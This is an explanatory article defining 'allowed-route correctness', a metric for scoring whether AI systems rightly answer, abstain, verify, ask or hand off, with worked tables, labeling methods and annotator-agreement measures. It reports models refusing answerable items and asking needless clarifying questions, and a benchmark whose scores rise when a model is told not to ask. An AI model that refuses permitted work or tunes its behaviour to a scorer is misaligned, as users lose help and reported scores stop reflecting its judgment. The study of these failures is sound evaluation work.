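# Allowed-Route Correctness: Scoring Whether a System Should Answer, Abstain, Verify or Ask

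## What allowed-route correctness measures

Allowed-route correctness scores AI systems on tests where answering is not always the right thing to do. Some questions have no answer, and some requests leave out a detail that only the user knows. A system earns credit on a test item if the item permits the kind of action it took and the action itself passes a check. Ordinary accuracy gives credit only for correct final answers, so a wrong answer, an "I don't know" and a sensible question to the user all score zero.

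The difference matters a lot for agents, which are language models that can call software tools to change records, place orders or send messages. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe an agent that lacks a parameter it needs. It scores well if it guesses the value and happens to complete the task, but if it stops to ask, it "may score poorly, or may not be counted at all". They find this in benchmarks such as AgentBench, a suite of agent tests. Its database scorer compares a fingerprint of the final table with that of the correct table, so an agent that guessed a record number gets the same mark as one that confirmed it first, provided the table comes out right. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make the same criticism of coding and database tests.

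Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, measured the effect on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a much-cited ranking of how well models use tools. Two of the four categories in its multi-turn part contain a turn where something is missing. In one item, the user wants to buy a stock but does not say which. The benchmark's task definition calls for a clarifying question there, but the scorer skips the turn because its reference list of tool calls is empty, so the model's score is the same whether it guesses the stock or asks. If the model asks once more before placing the order, the scripted user has no reply and the item fails.

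Liu and Han then matched 223 incomplete requests with complete versions of the same requests. They counted how often each model acted when it had the information and held back when it did not. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had the highest average of those two rates among seven models, at 80.7%. But it ranked sixth on the official score for the same incomplete requests, at 32.7%, well below a 9-billion-parameter open model at 52.5%. Adding one line that told gpt-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions. The official score still reflects how well a model executes the other turns of a task, but it is poor evidence of whether the model acts at the right times.

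### The five routes

A route, in the sense used here, is the type of action a system takes on an item. There are five. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention a payroll tool that needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason, and an assistant with such a tool can illustrate all of them:

- Answer: the user requests a $500 bonus for employee 4417 for finishing the March audit, and the assistant enters it.
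- Abstain: the user asks what Sarah's bonus will be in five years, and the assistant replies that it cannot know.
- Verify: the payroll system returned no confirmation, so the assistant looks up the record before it reports the bonus as paid.
- Ask for clarification: the user writes "give Sarah a bonus", and the assistant asks which Sarah, how much and why.
- Hand off: the bonus exceeds what the user may approve, and the assistant passes the request and its details to a manager.

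Carrying out the requested action counts as answering, since in both cases the system has settled on something definite.

A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a usable distinction between asking and abstaining. A system should ask when the user can resolve the problem by saying what they meant, without having to know the answer, and should abstain when the question is clear but the system does not know the answer. Some tests merge the two routes. Liu and Han note that paired suites such as *AgentAbstain* (2026) count a clarifying question as an abstention. This scoring shows whether an agent held back, but not whether it asked a question the user could act on.

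Verification raises a different complication because it seldom finishes the item. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) treat it as one of several "epistemic actions", a term from cognitive science for actions that improve the evidence for a later choice. Their decision rule compares the available epistemic actions by how much each should improve the later decision, minus the resources it uses. Committing at once is the option that uses no resources and adds no evidence. They group searching with asking a clarifying question because both bring in missing information. A scorer has reason to separate them, because a search uses computing time and a question uses the user's time.

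Tool calls also need to be split by what they do. *When2Call* (2025), a multiple-choice test of when models should use tools, sorts behavior into a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model cannot answer. Under the five routes, a tool call could be verification, such as checking an account balance, or a commitment, such as placing an order.

### Terms for the score

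An item's allowed set consists of the one or more routes that count as acceptable on it. The test's author fixes this set before running any system. "Give Sarah a bonus" allows only asking if nothing in the records shows which Sarah the user means. A question about the capital of Australia allows answering, and a lenient author might also allow verifying.

To commit is to give a definite answer or take a definite action. Three familiar measures depend on it:

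- Coverage is the share of items on which the system commits to an answer.
- Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those items alone.
- Strict accuracy is the share of all items on which it gave the correct final answer, with zero for every other outcome.

Strict accuracy equals coverage multiplied by selective accuracy. A system can therefore raise its selective accuracy by declining hard items, while its strict accuracy stays the same or falls.

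### The formula

Take a test of $n$ items. On item $i$ the system takes route $r_i$ with content $y_i$, where the content is the actual answer, question, lookup, refusal or hand-off message. The item has allowed set $A_i$. The score for the item is

$$
s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \in A_i \text{ and } y_i \text{ passes the check for route } r_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

and allowed-route correctness is the mean over items:

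$$
\text{allowed-route correctness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .
$$

The check depends on the route. An answer passes if it matches the answer key. A clarifying question might pass if it names the missing detail, and a hand-off if the message reaches the right person with what they need to decide. An abstention may pass automatically, or only if the system gives the right reason.

The route-only score omits the content check and is the share of items on which $r_i \in A_i$, so it is never lower than allowed-route correctness. Strict accuracy can be higher or lower than either score. If every item allows only answering, strict accuracy equals allowed-route correctness. If an item requires the system to ask a question, a lucky guess counts towards strict accuracy but not towards allowed-route correctness.

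An invented ten-item test shows how much the measures can differ. Six items allow only answering, two are incomplete requests that allow only asking, one allows only abstaining, and one allows verifying or handing off. The answer key also records a value for each missing detail, as BFCL's reference does. One system, the guesser, answers everything, getting five of the six answer-only items right and guessing one of the two missing details correctly. A more careful system gets the same five right and takes an allowed route on all ten items, but one of its two clarifying questions is too vague to pass the check.

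| Measure | Guesser | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 83% |
| Strict accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Route-only score | 60% | 100% |
| Allowed-route correctness | 50% | 80% |

Strict accuracy ranks the guesser higher only because of one lucky guess. The route-only score ranks the careful system higher but overstates its performance, because it gives full credit for asking a question that would not have helped.

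The two route scores can differ widely. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pair of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which chose the right type of response on 92.57% of 4,320 tasks, but only 50.79% of its responses also had content that the checker accepted. Some of that gap arose because the test's prompts did not consistently state the format that the checker required. Anyone reporting both scores has to look at why responses failed, because a content check can reject good responses.

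### The name and its neighbors

"Allowed-route correctness" is not an established name. Searches in December 2026 turned up no paper that defines it, so the definition above is a stipulation. Several papers use nearby terms for something closer to the route-only score:

- *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, has a "route accuracy" that measures whether an agent held back from computations it should not run. Experts review the validity of its claims separately.
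- *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), on automated operations research, has a "terminal-action accuracy" that is likewise independent of whether the content is correct. It counts a proper escalation as a safe action and not as a solved problem.
- *AgentAbstain* scores only the decision to act or abstain, and states outright that none of its metrics measures task success.

The word "routing" is more likely to cause confusion. Here it means choosing the type of action before the model writes its reply, as it does in *Route Before Response* (2026), a paper on customer-service software. In much current work it means choosing which model handles a query. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) covers methods for picking the most suitable model from a pool, and *Breaking the Tie* (2026) formally defines routing as a function from queries to models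 that maximizes expected utility. A system could send every query to the best available model and still answer requests it should have asked about.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of crediting a system for holding back is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the system that would make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate when reading characters blurred by bad printing or noise. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a general relation between errors and rejections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work, in which a model returns either a prediction or a special rejection symbol, and a human expert may take over the rejected cases. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) brought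 the idea to question answering in 2001. *Overview of the TREC 2001 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the organizers stopped guaranteeing that the document collection held an answer, and systems could return "NIL" when they found none. NIST's *Main Task* (2002) lists 49 questions for which NIL was the accepted response, so the allowed set for each was, in effect, abstention alone. In *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) showed that accuracy can hide differences in how often systems answer wrongly. Two systems in a 2009 European evaluation both had an accuracy of 0.47 on 500 questions, but one gave 156 wrong answers and left 107 questions blank, while the other gave 264 wrong answers and left none blank. Peñas and Rodrigo proposed a measure called c@1, which gives partial credit for unanswered questions.

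The main reference for language models is *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues. It defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a matter of degree, from an outright refusal to an answer that expresses uncertainty. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know; the model may have too little confidence in its answer; or answering may conflict with human values, for example by compromising someone's safety or privacy. In the formal version, a system designer scores each ground between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into a degree of refusal. A zero on any ground makes the system abstain fully.

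Their survey also contains the closest metric to a two-route version of the formula above. "Abstention accuracy" is the proportion of all items on which a system either answered correctly when it should have answered or abstained when it should have abstained. This equals allowed-route correctness on a test where each item allows only answering or only abstaining, and any refusal passes the check. The five routes separate cases that are grouped together in the survey. An ambiguous query, for example, is a reason to abstain in the survey's scheme but usually a reason to ask in this one. Wen and colleagues partly make the same distinction when they write that abstaining should lead to asking the user for more information or retrieving it.

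Of the three grounds, whether a model knows enough to answer is the hardest to turn into a label, because it depends on the model. The test's author can judge whether a question has an answer from the question, and whether answering would do harm from the request and a written policy. But a system that knows about an obscure medieval treaty should answer a question about it, while a system that doesn't should decline. An allowed set fixed in advance can accommodate both systems only by permitting every system to take either route.

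## Deciding which routes each test item allows

The allowed set for an item is a judgment by the test authors, and every later score depends on it. They can judge from the item alone, by asking whether the question has an answer and the request is complete. They can instead ask whether the system knows enough to answer. Or they can allow the routes that a competent person would accept given the consequences of a mistake or a delay. These approaches can produce different allowed sets for the same item.

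### Labels based on the item

An author working from the item checks whether a question is unanswerable or ambiguous, or whether a request leaves out a detail. Abstaining suits an unanswerable question, and asking suits an ambiguous question or incomplete request if there is a user to ask. Neither route fits well when the evidence supplied with a question contradicts itself.

The author labels each item once and every system is scored against the same key, so scores are comparable across systems. But labeling still involves judgment. AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, includes "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", with separate answers for 2014, 2016 and 2017. *What Is a Clarification?* disputes that this question is ambiguous, because "latest" picks out one answer and the added years change the question. It accepts that "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?"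 is ambiguous, since the question could refer to either of two events.

Item-based labels can't measure how well a system judges its own knowledge. If an item allows only answering, a system that admits it doesn't know gets the same zero as one that refuses a question it could easily have answered.

### Labels based on the system

*What Is a Clarification?* proposes labels that depend on the model. Its main example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question has two correct answers whichever model receives it, but a given model may know both, one or neither. If $M(x)$ is the set of correct answers to question $x$ that the model can reliably give, the label follows from its size:

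$$
\text{label}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{abstain} & \text{if } |M(x)| = 0,\\ \text{answer} & \text{if } |M(x)| = 1,\\ \text{clarify} & \text{if } |M(x)| \ge 2. \end{cases}
$$

The paper compares two sets of instructions that tell a model to choose ANSWER, CLARIFY or ABSTAIN. The generic set is the one described earlier, which calls for clarifying when the user can resolve the problem by stating their intent. The model-dependent set calls for clarifying only when the model can reliably give different answers under at least two readings. If it can give exactly one, it should answer, even if the question has other plausible readings. On a clear question the two sets agree, since both then depend on whether the model knows the answer. They come apart on the snake question:

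| What the model knows | Generic instructions | Model-dependent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both films | Clarify | Clarify |
| Only the 2016 film | Clarify | Answer "Scarlett Johansson" |
| Neither film | Clarify | Abstain |

The last row supports the model-dependent label, because a model that knows neither film can't use the user's reply. The middle row is harder to defend, because a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong actor and no hint that the question had two readings. The paper acknowledges that $M(x)$ leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer. A test author who cares about that user should include asking among the allowed routes.

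The labeling has to be repeated for every model tested. The researchers had the model answer each disambiguated version of a question ten times, and counted the answer as known if at least nine replies matched the correct one. They did this for two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.5, using 1,000 AmbigQA questions and a hand-checked set of 100.

They also built CircleClar, which estimates $M(x)$ without the answer key. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question for each one, and answers that question ten times. CircleClar keeps a candidate if it appears in at least 60% of the replies. In most settings, choosing the route from the size of the estimated set gave the best balanced accuracy, which weights the three routes equally. Putting the model-dependent rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement over the generic instructions, so describing the rule to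 a model is not enough to make it follow it well. The estimates are still rough. On the 100 checked questions, CircleClar recovered the exact set for 54 with GPT-5.4-mini and 35 with GPT-5.5.

The choice of basis also affected how well other methods scored. Most existing ambiguity detectors performed close to random guessing on the model-dependent labels, although earlier work had found that they did well on labels that described the question alone.

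Model-dependent labels show how well a system acts on what it knows, but they can't rank systems by usefulness. If a system knows nothing about films, every film question is labeled "abstain" for it, so it can score 100% by always abstaining. A better-informed system has to sort the same questions into three groups. Even two versions of one system are hard to compare, because further training changes what the system knows and therefore changes the labels.

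### When a missing detail does not matter

An incomplete request doesn't always need a question. Li and colleagues derive the right decision by computation, on tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. For each possible way $w$ of filling the gap, a solver finds the set $S(w)$ of actions that would be acceptable. It then takes the actions common to all of those sets:

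$$
R = \bigcap_{w} S(w).
$$

If $R$ contains any action, the system should take one. If $R$ is empty but every $S(w)$ is nonempty, the system should ask. If the stated requirements rule out every action, it should propose relaxing one of them.

In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants the apartment whose worst rank is best. With complete rankings, Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while every other apartment is somebody's last choice. If one resident hasn't said which of Apartments 1 and 3 is their second choice and which is their third, Apartment 1 wins either way, so the system should choose it without asking. If that resident instead hasn't said which of Apartments 1 and 2 is their third choice and which is their last, the one they rank third wins, so the system has to ask.

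Claude-5-Sonnet made the corresponding mistake in a scheduling task. A participant had not compared time slots T3 and T4, and the model asked for that comparison. But T2 was an optimal slot whatever the reply, so asking was the wrong decision. A test that labeled every incomplete request "ask" would have marked it correct.

Such labels can show that a system intervenes too often. Half of the 4,320 tasks called for action, and Li and colleagues found that these accounted for 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 decision errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. The tasks are paired so that the same kind of gap or constraint blocks action in one but not the other, which means a system that always asks can't get both right. GPT-6-Astra got both decisions right in 85.56% of pairs.

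The apartment tasks also include a case where asking about the user's preferences can't help. If the rent limit is 7,000 and the commute limit is 18 minutes, no apartment qualifies, so the system has to propose a change, such as raising the rent limit to 10,000. Of the five routes, this is closest to asking, because the user has to agree to the change.

The method requires a finite list of actions and an explicit rule for judging them, which most open-ended requests lack. An author can still approximate it manually by listing the plausible ways to fill in the missing information, writing the best reply for each, and checking whether one reply would work for all of them.

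### Labels based on consequences

The computed rule doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. Li and colleagues note that it differs from a policy that may accept a compromise with some worst-case loss. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table "around seven", and both 7:00 and 7:15 are free. Neither time is best under every reading, so under the rule the assistant should ask, but most competent assistants would book one. An assistant should, however, ask before choosing between two bank accounts for a large transfer.

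A consequence-based label therefore needs a written description of the setting that covers who the user is, whether they can reply, what happens if the system is wrong, and whether anyone can undo it. Annotators can then mark every route they would accept from a competent colleague in that position. They should take particular care with abstaining because it is rarely harmful in itself. The benchmark HazardWeaver accepts abstaining only when the system cannot reach any valid route.

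These labels come closest to what a deployer cares about, but they don't transfer between settings. A guess that is acceptable in a pub quiz may be unacceptable in a pharmacy, so comparing a system's scores in the two settings doesn't show whether its judgment is better in one of them.

The bases can be combined. A practical order is to first use the item to identify what is missing, then use the computed rule or its manual version to see whether the gap changes the decision, and finally use the consequences to settle which of the remaining routes are acceptable. The system's own knowledge is better kept out of the main key and reported as a separate score.

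### One accepted route or several

Many items have more than one acceptable route. If a customer's refund request lacks an order number, an assistant could ask for it or look it up in the account. If the answer key lists only "ask", the lookup counts as wrong, even though the customer might prefer it.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a formal treatment of the alternative. They design small models for decisions such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court communication. The training target for a question can be one accepted option, a set $A$ of accepted options, any of which is correct, or a probability distribution. For an accepted set, the main part of the loss is

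$$
-\log \sum_{k \in A} p_k ,
$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to option $k$. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to asking, 0.4 to looking up the order and 0.1 to guessing. If only asking is correct, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes probability away from the lookup as well as from the guess. If both asking and looking up are correct, the loss falls to 0.11 and only the guess counts against the model. Antunes and colleagues define these targets but don't test whether they work better than single ones.

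Research on a related problem, how to check language models that grade other models' output, suggests that single labels can mislead. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from a response set, where a rater marks every reasonable option. In a test with five commercial models rating toxic comments, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

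Annotators should mark every acceptable route from the start, because making them choose only one can hide both agreement and disagreement. If ten annotators all accept both asking and handing off, they may split five to five when forced to choose, which looks like deep disagreement. They may also all choose "ask" but disagree about whether handing off would be acceptable too. The drawback of allowing more routes is that credit becomes easier to earn.

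### Why "decline" may need to be split

A single "decline" label has the opposite fault, because it combines cases that call for different next steps. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied language models that judge factual claims from supplied evidence. The models could return SUPPORTS, REFUTES, INSUFFICIENT (missing evidence) or CONFLICTING (materially mixed evidence). One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned REFUTES with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was CONFLICTING.

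More searching may resolve an INSUFFICIENT case, so verification belongs in its allowed set if the system has a search tool. In a CONFLICTING case the system already has both sides. It should report the conflict, or pass the case to someone with the authority to settle it. The panel's results on the two groups were:

| Dataset's label | Panel chose CONFLICTING | Panel chose INSUFFICIENT | Panel chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES |
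|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTING (150 claims) | 116 (77%) | 6 (4%) | 28 (19%) |
| INSUFFICIENT (35 claims) | 5 (14%) | 24 (69%) | 6 (17%) |

With a merged "decline" label, the panel would score 81% on the conflicting claims and 83% on the insufficient ones. Merging would hide only 11 errors among 185 claims, so the main reason to split the label is that the two kinds of claim need different remedies.

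Leaving out the conflict label does much more damage. When the models could choose only SUPPORTS, REFUTES or "not enough information", a single model picked a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims, and the panel's majority vote did so on 88.7%. The third option didn't fit these claims because it stood for missing evidence.

Models often pick a side on conflicting claims even when they can answer CONFLICTING. Xu also tested four newer models individually, and they picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims and 8.6% to 28.6% of the insufficient ones. Those rates came from a prompt that strongly favored CONFLICTING and included three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only briefly defined each label, the rates on conflicting claims rose to between 59.3% and 64.4%. The extra label can also be applied wrongly, as when the three-model panel returned CONFLICTING on 17 of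 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

The same label for declining can also mean different things at different points in a task. In the design by Antunes and colleagues, "none of these" at the top of an organization chart means the communication doesn't concern the institution. Lower down, it means the communication belongs to the current unit but to none of its subunits. An answer key with only one "decline" label would not distinguish these two cases.

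### A drug dose with the weight missing

AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions they should not answer. One of its questions is about a drug dose that depends on an unstated body weight. In an invented version, a parent writes, "The doctor prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per dose, up to 200 mg. How many milligrams do I give my son?"

A single number is not allowed. The dose is 60 mg for a 12 kg child and 100 mg for a 20 kg child, so no number is right for every plausible weight. A single number is still not allowed if the system happens to guess the child's correct dose, because the parent can't know that the guess is right.

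Asking is allowed, and the question passes its check if it requests the child's weight. A bare "I can't answer that" is not allowed, because the parent can easily supply what is missing. The author can count a reply as asking if it says that the dose depends on the child's weight, because the parent then knows what to send.

Whether an item allows verification depends on the system's tools. A system with only web search can't find this child's weight, so it has no useful way to verify. A pharmacy's assistant might find the weight in the child's record and then calculate the dose, but the check should require a recent entry because children grow.

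Whether the system may hand off also depends on the setting. Handing off is allowed if the system can pass the prescription to a pharmacist with a note that the weight is missing. In an ordinary chat, telling the parent to call a pharmacist counts as abstaining with advice, because the system doesn't pass anything to the pharmacist.

The difficult case is a conditional answer, such as "Multiply his weight in kilograms by 5, and give no more than 200 mg. At 12 kg, that is 60 mg." The instruction is correct for every weight, and a parent who knows the weight can use it immediately. It should be allowed, but only if it specifies kilograms, because a parent who uses 26 pounds in the formula gets 130 mg when the right dose is about 59 mg.

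The author must also decide how to record this reply. Recording it as an answer would add "answer" to the allowed set, so the route-only score would also credit a reply that guesses a number. Recording it as asking is safer, because the reply doesn't commit to a dose and states what the parent must supply.

| Route | Chat without tools | Pharmacy assistant with records and a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
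| Answer with one number | Not allowed | Not allowed before it finds the weight |
| Abstain | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Verify | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Ask, or give a conditional answer | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hand off | Not allowed | Allowed |

A small change to the item reverses the label for answering. Suppose the parent adds that the son is a teenager who weighs "somewhere over 50 kg". The formula then gives at least 250 mg, which is above the 200 mg limit, so the dose is 200 mg whatever his exact weight. Answering is now right, and the system no longer needs to ask for his weight. Including both versions in a test shows whether a system detects the difference.

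### Measuring agreement on sets

At least two annotators should label the items independently, so that the author can see how much the allowed sets depend on who wrote them. Because each label is a set, two annotators can partly agree. *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus in which annotators mark every catalogue feature that matches a mention of a car feature, uses four agreement measures that also suit allowed sets.

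- Exact match is the share of items on which two annotators chose identical sets.
- Dice gives partial credit for overlap. It is twice the number of shared routes divided by the total size of the two sets.
- Cohen's kappa treats each route as a separate yes-or-no decision and corrects for agreement by chance.
- Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance compares whole sets and also corrects for chance. MASI starts from the shared routes as a fraction of all the routes that either annotator chose, and lowers the result further when the sets differ.

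If one annotator allows only asking and another allows asking or handing off, exact match gives 0 and Dice gives 0.67. A simpler measure, Hamming agreement, is the share of routes on which the annotators made the same decision, including routes both left out. It gives 0.8 here, because they agree on four of the five routes.

Hamming agreement can be badly inflated because it counts routes that both annotators rule out. An annotator who allows only asking and one who allows only abstaining share no allowed route, but they still agree on three routes out of five. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) give a small example in which nobody used 20 of the 31 possible labels. Raw agreement was 0.914 with all the labels and 0.758 without the unused ones. Agreement corrected for chance, based on how often annotators chose each label, was 0.232 in both cases. A test in which no system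 can hand off should therefore not offer that route to annotators.

Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.
$$

Xu gives an example of why the correction matters. Two reviewers labeled the same 20 claims with five possible decisions and agreed on 10, for a kappa of 0.349. When Xu reduced the decisions to whether or not to preserve the conflict, they agreed on 15 claims (75%), but kappa fell to -0.136. One reviewer had labeled three claims as true conflicts and the other had labeled two, with no overlap. Because both reviewers said "no" to nearly all the claims, chance would have produced 78% agreement. This was a small pilot, and Xu did not complete the full review, so the error rates above rely on the dataset's own labels.

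Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting results for each label alongside the overall figure. They advise against universal cutoffs for "good" agreement because the achievable level depends on the number of annotators and on how common each label is. For allowed sets, a sensible minimum is to report exact match, kappa for each route, and alpha with MASI.

### What to do with disputed items

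Some disputes come from a flaw in the item. In a separate reading of the 20 claims, one person judged that nine had no determinate truth condition. Four lacked a date, and four used a word such as "unfair" without a criterion. Annotators cannot settle such an item by discussing it until the author rewrites it. Other disputes come from a lapse of attention or a misread instruction, and the annotators can correct those together. The author should still report how much the annotators agreed before the discussion.

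The remaining disagreements are real, and they are often about whether a route is worth its drawbacks. One nurse may accept a hand-off that another considers a waste of a pharmacist's time. To turn such votes into a set of allowed routes, the test author can apply a rule that Guerdan and colleagues use for ratings and include a route if at least a share $\tau$ of the annotators accepts it. With $\tau = 1$ the set contains only routes that everyone accepts, while with a very low $\tau$ it contains any route that anyone accepts. Choosing $\tau$ is a policy decision, and the test author should make it before running any system.

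Suppose ten annotators label the pharmacy version of the drug-dose item. All ten accept asking, seven accept verifying, four accept handing off and one accepts abstaining. A threshold of 0.5 allows asking and verifying, while a threshold of 0.3 also allows handing off. The author can compute every system's score at both thresholds. If the ranking of systems changes, the comparison depends on the disputed routes, and readers need to see both results. If no route reaches the threshold for an item, the author should leave that item out of the main score and publish the votes.

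## Scoring the route and the answer together

Strict accuracy and allowed-route correctness ranked the two systems differently in the earlier ten-item test. A larger invented test of 100 items shows where each point of such a difference comes from. System G always answers, while System S sometimes abstains or looks something up first.

| Items | System G | System S |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that allow only answering | Answers 60, 48 correctly | Answers 54, 46 correctly; abstains on 6 |
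| 20 that allow only abstaining | Answers 20 | Abstains on 16; answers 4 |
| 20 that allow answering or verifying | Answers 20, 10 correctly | Verifies 14; answers 6, 5 correctly |

Suppose that S's 16 permitted abstentions and 14 lookups all pass their content checks, and that an item ends with the lookup. The scores, with the three groups in order, are:

| Measure | System G | System S |
|---|---|---|
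| Strict accuracy | 48 + 0 + 10 = 58 | 46 + 0 + 5 = 51 |
| Route-only score | 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 | 54 + 16 + 20 = 90 |
| Allowed-route correctness | 48 + 0 + 10 = 58 | 46 + 16 + 19 = 81 |

Under strict accuracy, G scores seven points higher than S. Two of those points come from the first group, where S abstained on six items it should have answered. The other five come from the third group, where S gets no credit for its lookups.

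The route-only score puts S ahead by ten points. S loses six points for its false refusals and gains 16 for abstaining where it should. But this measure gives G full credit for 22 wrong answers, because answering was a permitted route on those items. A system that replied "Paris" to every question would also score 80. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) defines a similar measure, "route accuracy", for a database assistant. It checks whether the assistant correctly chose to answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. A separate measure checks whether the database returned the right result.

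Allowed-route correctness removes the credit for wrong answers, which lowers G by 22 points and S by nine. G's score now equals its strict accuracy, because G always answers. S leads by 23 points overall. It is two points behind in the first group, 16 ahead in the second and nine ahead in the third. Strict accuracy ranks G first because it gives S no credit for 30 responses that the answer key permits.

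This reversal doesn't need a generous content check, because S already has 51 points from correct answers and overtakes G if just eight of those 30 responses pass. It does depend on ending each item at the lookup. If S could go on to answer after each lookup and got at least eight of the 14 right, it would lead on strict accuracy too.

The ranking also depends on the mix of items. If a test had only the first two kinds of item and both systems kept the same success rates, S would lead once abstain-only items made up more than 4% of the total. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, reports a similar shift. On 90 answerable questions, two systems scored about 0.10 points above a third on a scale from 0 to 2. When ten unanswerable questions were added, both fell slightly behind the third system, because its clean refusals earned full credit. All of these differences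 are within the margin of error. A fourth system's lead of 0.141 on the answerable questions was outside that margin, but it shrank to 0.060 on the full set and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Scoring the groups separately and then combining the results can reduce the dependence on the mix. *Dr. No* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable items and accuracy on unanswerable ones. In the first two groups of the example, this gives S 78% and G zero. However authors combine the groups, they should report the number of items of each kind with the score.

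### Checking how the system reached its answer

A system can reach a correct final answer by a method it had no good reason to use. *HazardWeaver* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 141 tasks in natural-hazard analysis, such as estimating the extent of a flood or the track of a cyclone. Here a "route" is a scientific method, for example a physical simulation or a statistical model, and 96 of the tasks offer more than one. The allowed set therefore contains acceptable ways of answering, and it includes abstaining only under a strict condition.

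Their main score, Decision-Constrained Accuracy (DCA), has one formula for results and another for abstentions:

$$
\text{DCA} = \begin{cases} E \cdot V_{\text{route}} \cdot V_{\text{prov}} \cdot V_{\text{exec}} & \text{if the agent submits a result},\\ V_{\text{abs}} \cdot V_{\text{route}} \cdot V_{\text{exec}} & \text{if the agent abstains}. \end{cases}
$$

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single failure brings the item's score to zero.

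- $E$ is 1 if the result passes the task's own test, such as a limit on the error in flood depth.
- $V_{\text{route}}$ is 1 if every method the agent committed to was eligible at that moment, meaning that its scientific conditions held and the agent had the data and tools to run it.
- $V_{\text{prov}}$ is 1 if the result traces back to a method that the agent actually ran.
- $V_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the steps fit together, use no information from after the task's cutoff date and stay within the budget.
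- $V_{\text{abs}}$ is 1 if abstaining was justified.

In one failed run, the task required the whole chain from wildfire through rainfall to debris flow, but the agent chose a method that estimates only the volume of debris. The number was scientifically meaningful, but it didn't complete the task.

The rule for abstaining looks beyond the agent's current position. An agent that has no eligible method left may still be able to request a missing observation or replace a broken tool. Let $\text{Rec}(s,b)$ be the set of states it can reach by such steps from its current state $s$ with remaining budget $b$, and let $R(s')$ be the eligible methods in state $s'$. Then

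$$
V_{\text{abs}} = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \bigcup_{s' \in \text{Rec}(s,b)} R(s') = \varnothing .
$$

Abstaining earns credit only if none of those states has an eligible method. An agent that runs out of time hasn't shown this. Abstaining at the start earns no credit, since every task has at least one eligible method then. Zhu and colleagues checked the scorer on 160 constructed cases, including justified and unjustified abstentions, and it scored all of them as expected. They don't report how many abstentions earned credit in the main experiment, so its results are mostly evidence about choosing and running methods.

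Their agent, also named HazardWeaver, scored 89.4%. The best of ten baselines, which prompts the model to plan before acting, scored 41.1%. The difference was much larger on tasks with several methods (93.8% against 33.3%) than on tasks with one (80.0% against 57.8%).

The comparison is hard to interpret because the same team built the agent, the registry of methods and the benchmark. The agent screens methods with the same kind of conditions that the benchmark uses to score them. When Zhu and colleagues removed those conditions from the agent, its score on the tasks with several methods fell from 93.8% to 45.8%. As precautions, they froze the benchmark's judgments before any run and hid them from the agents, and a human review of a sample found no valid method missing from the registry. Still, a test on tasks and methods that another team had registered would be much stronger evidence for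 the agent, though the scoring rule doesn't depend on the agent's results.

The results also show why a scorer must apply the checks item by item. With Mixtral as the underlying language model, the agent produced valid outputs on 112 of 141 tasks (79.4%) and valid trajectories (the sequences of steps it took) on 130 (92.2%), but it earned DCA credit on only 99 (70.2%). At least 13 valid outputs earned no credit. At least 101 tasks must have passed on both output and trajectory, and at least two of these earned no credit because DCA also checks the choice of method. With another model, OLMo, at least 13 tasks passed on both and still failed that check. Averaging or multiplying the separate output and trajectory rates would not produce these figures.

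### Right content, wrong decision to act

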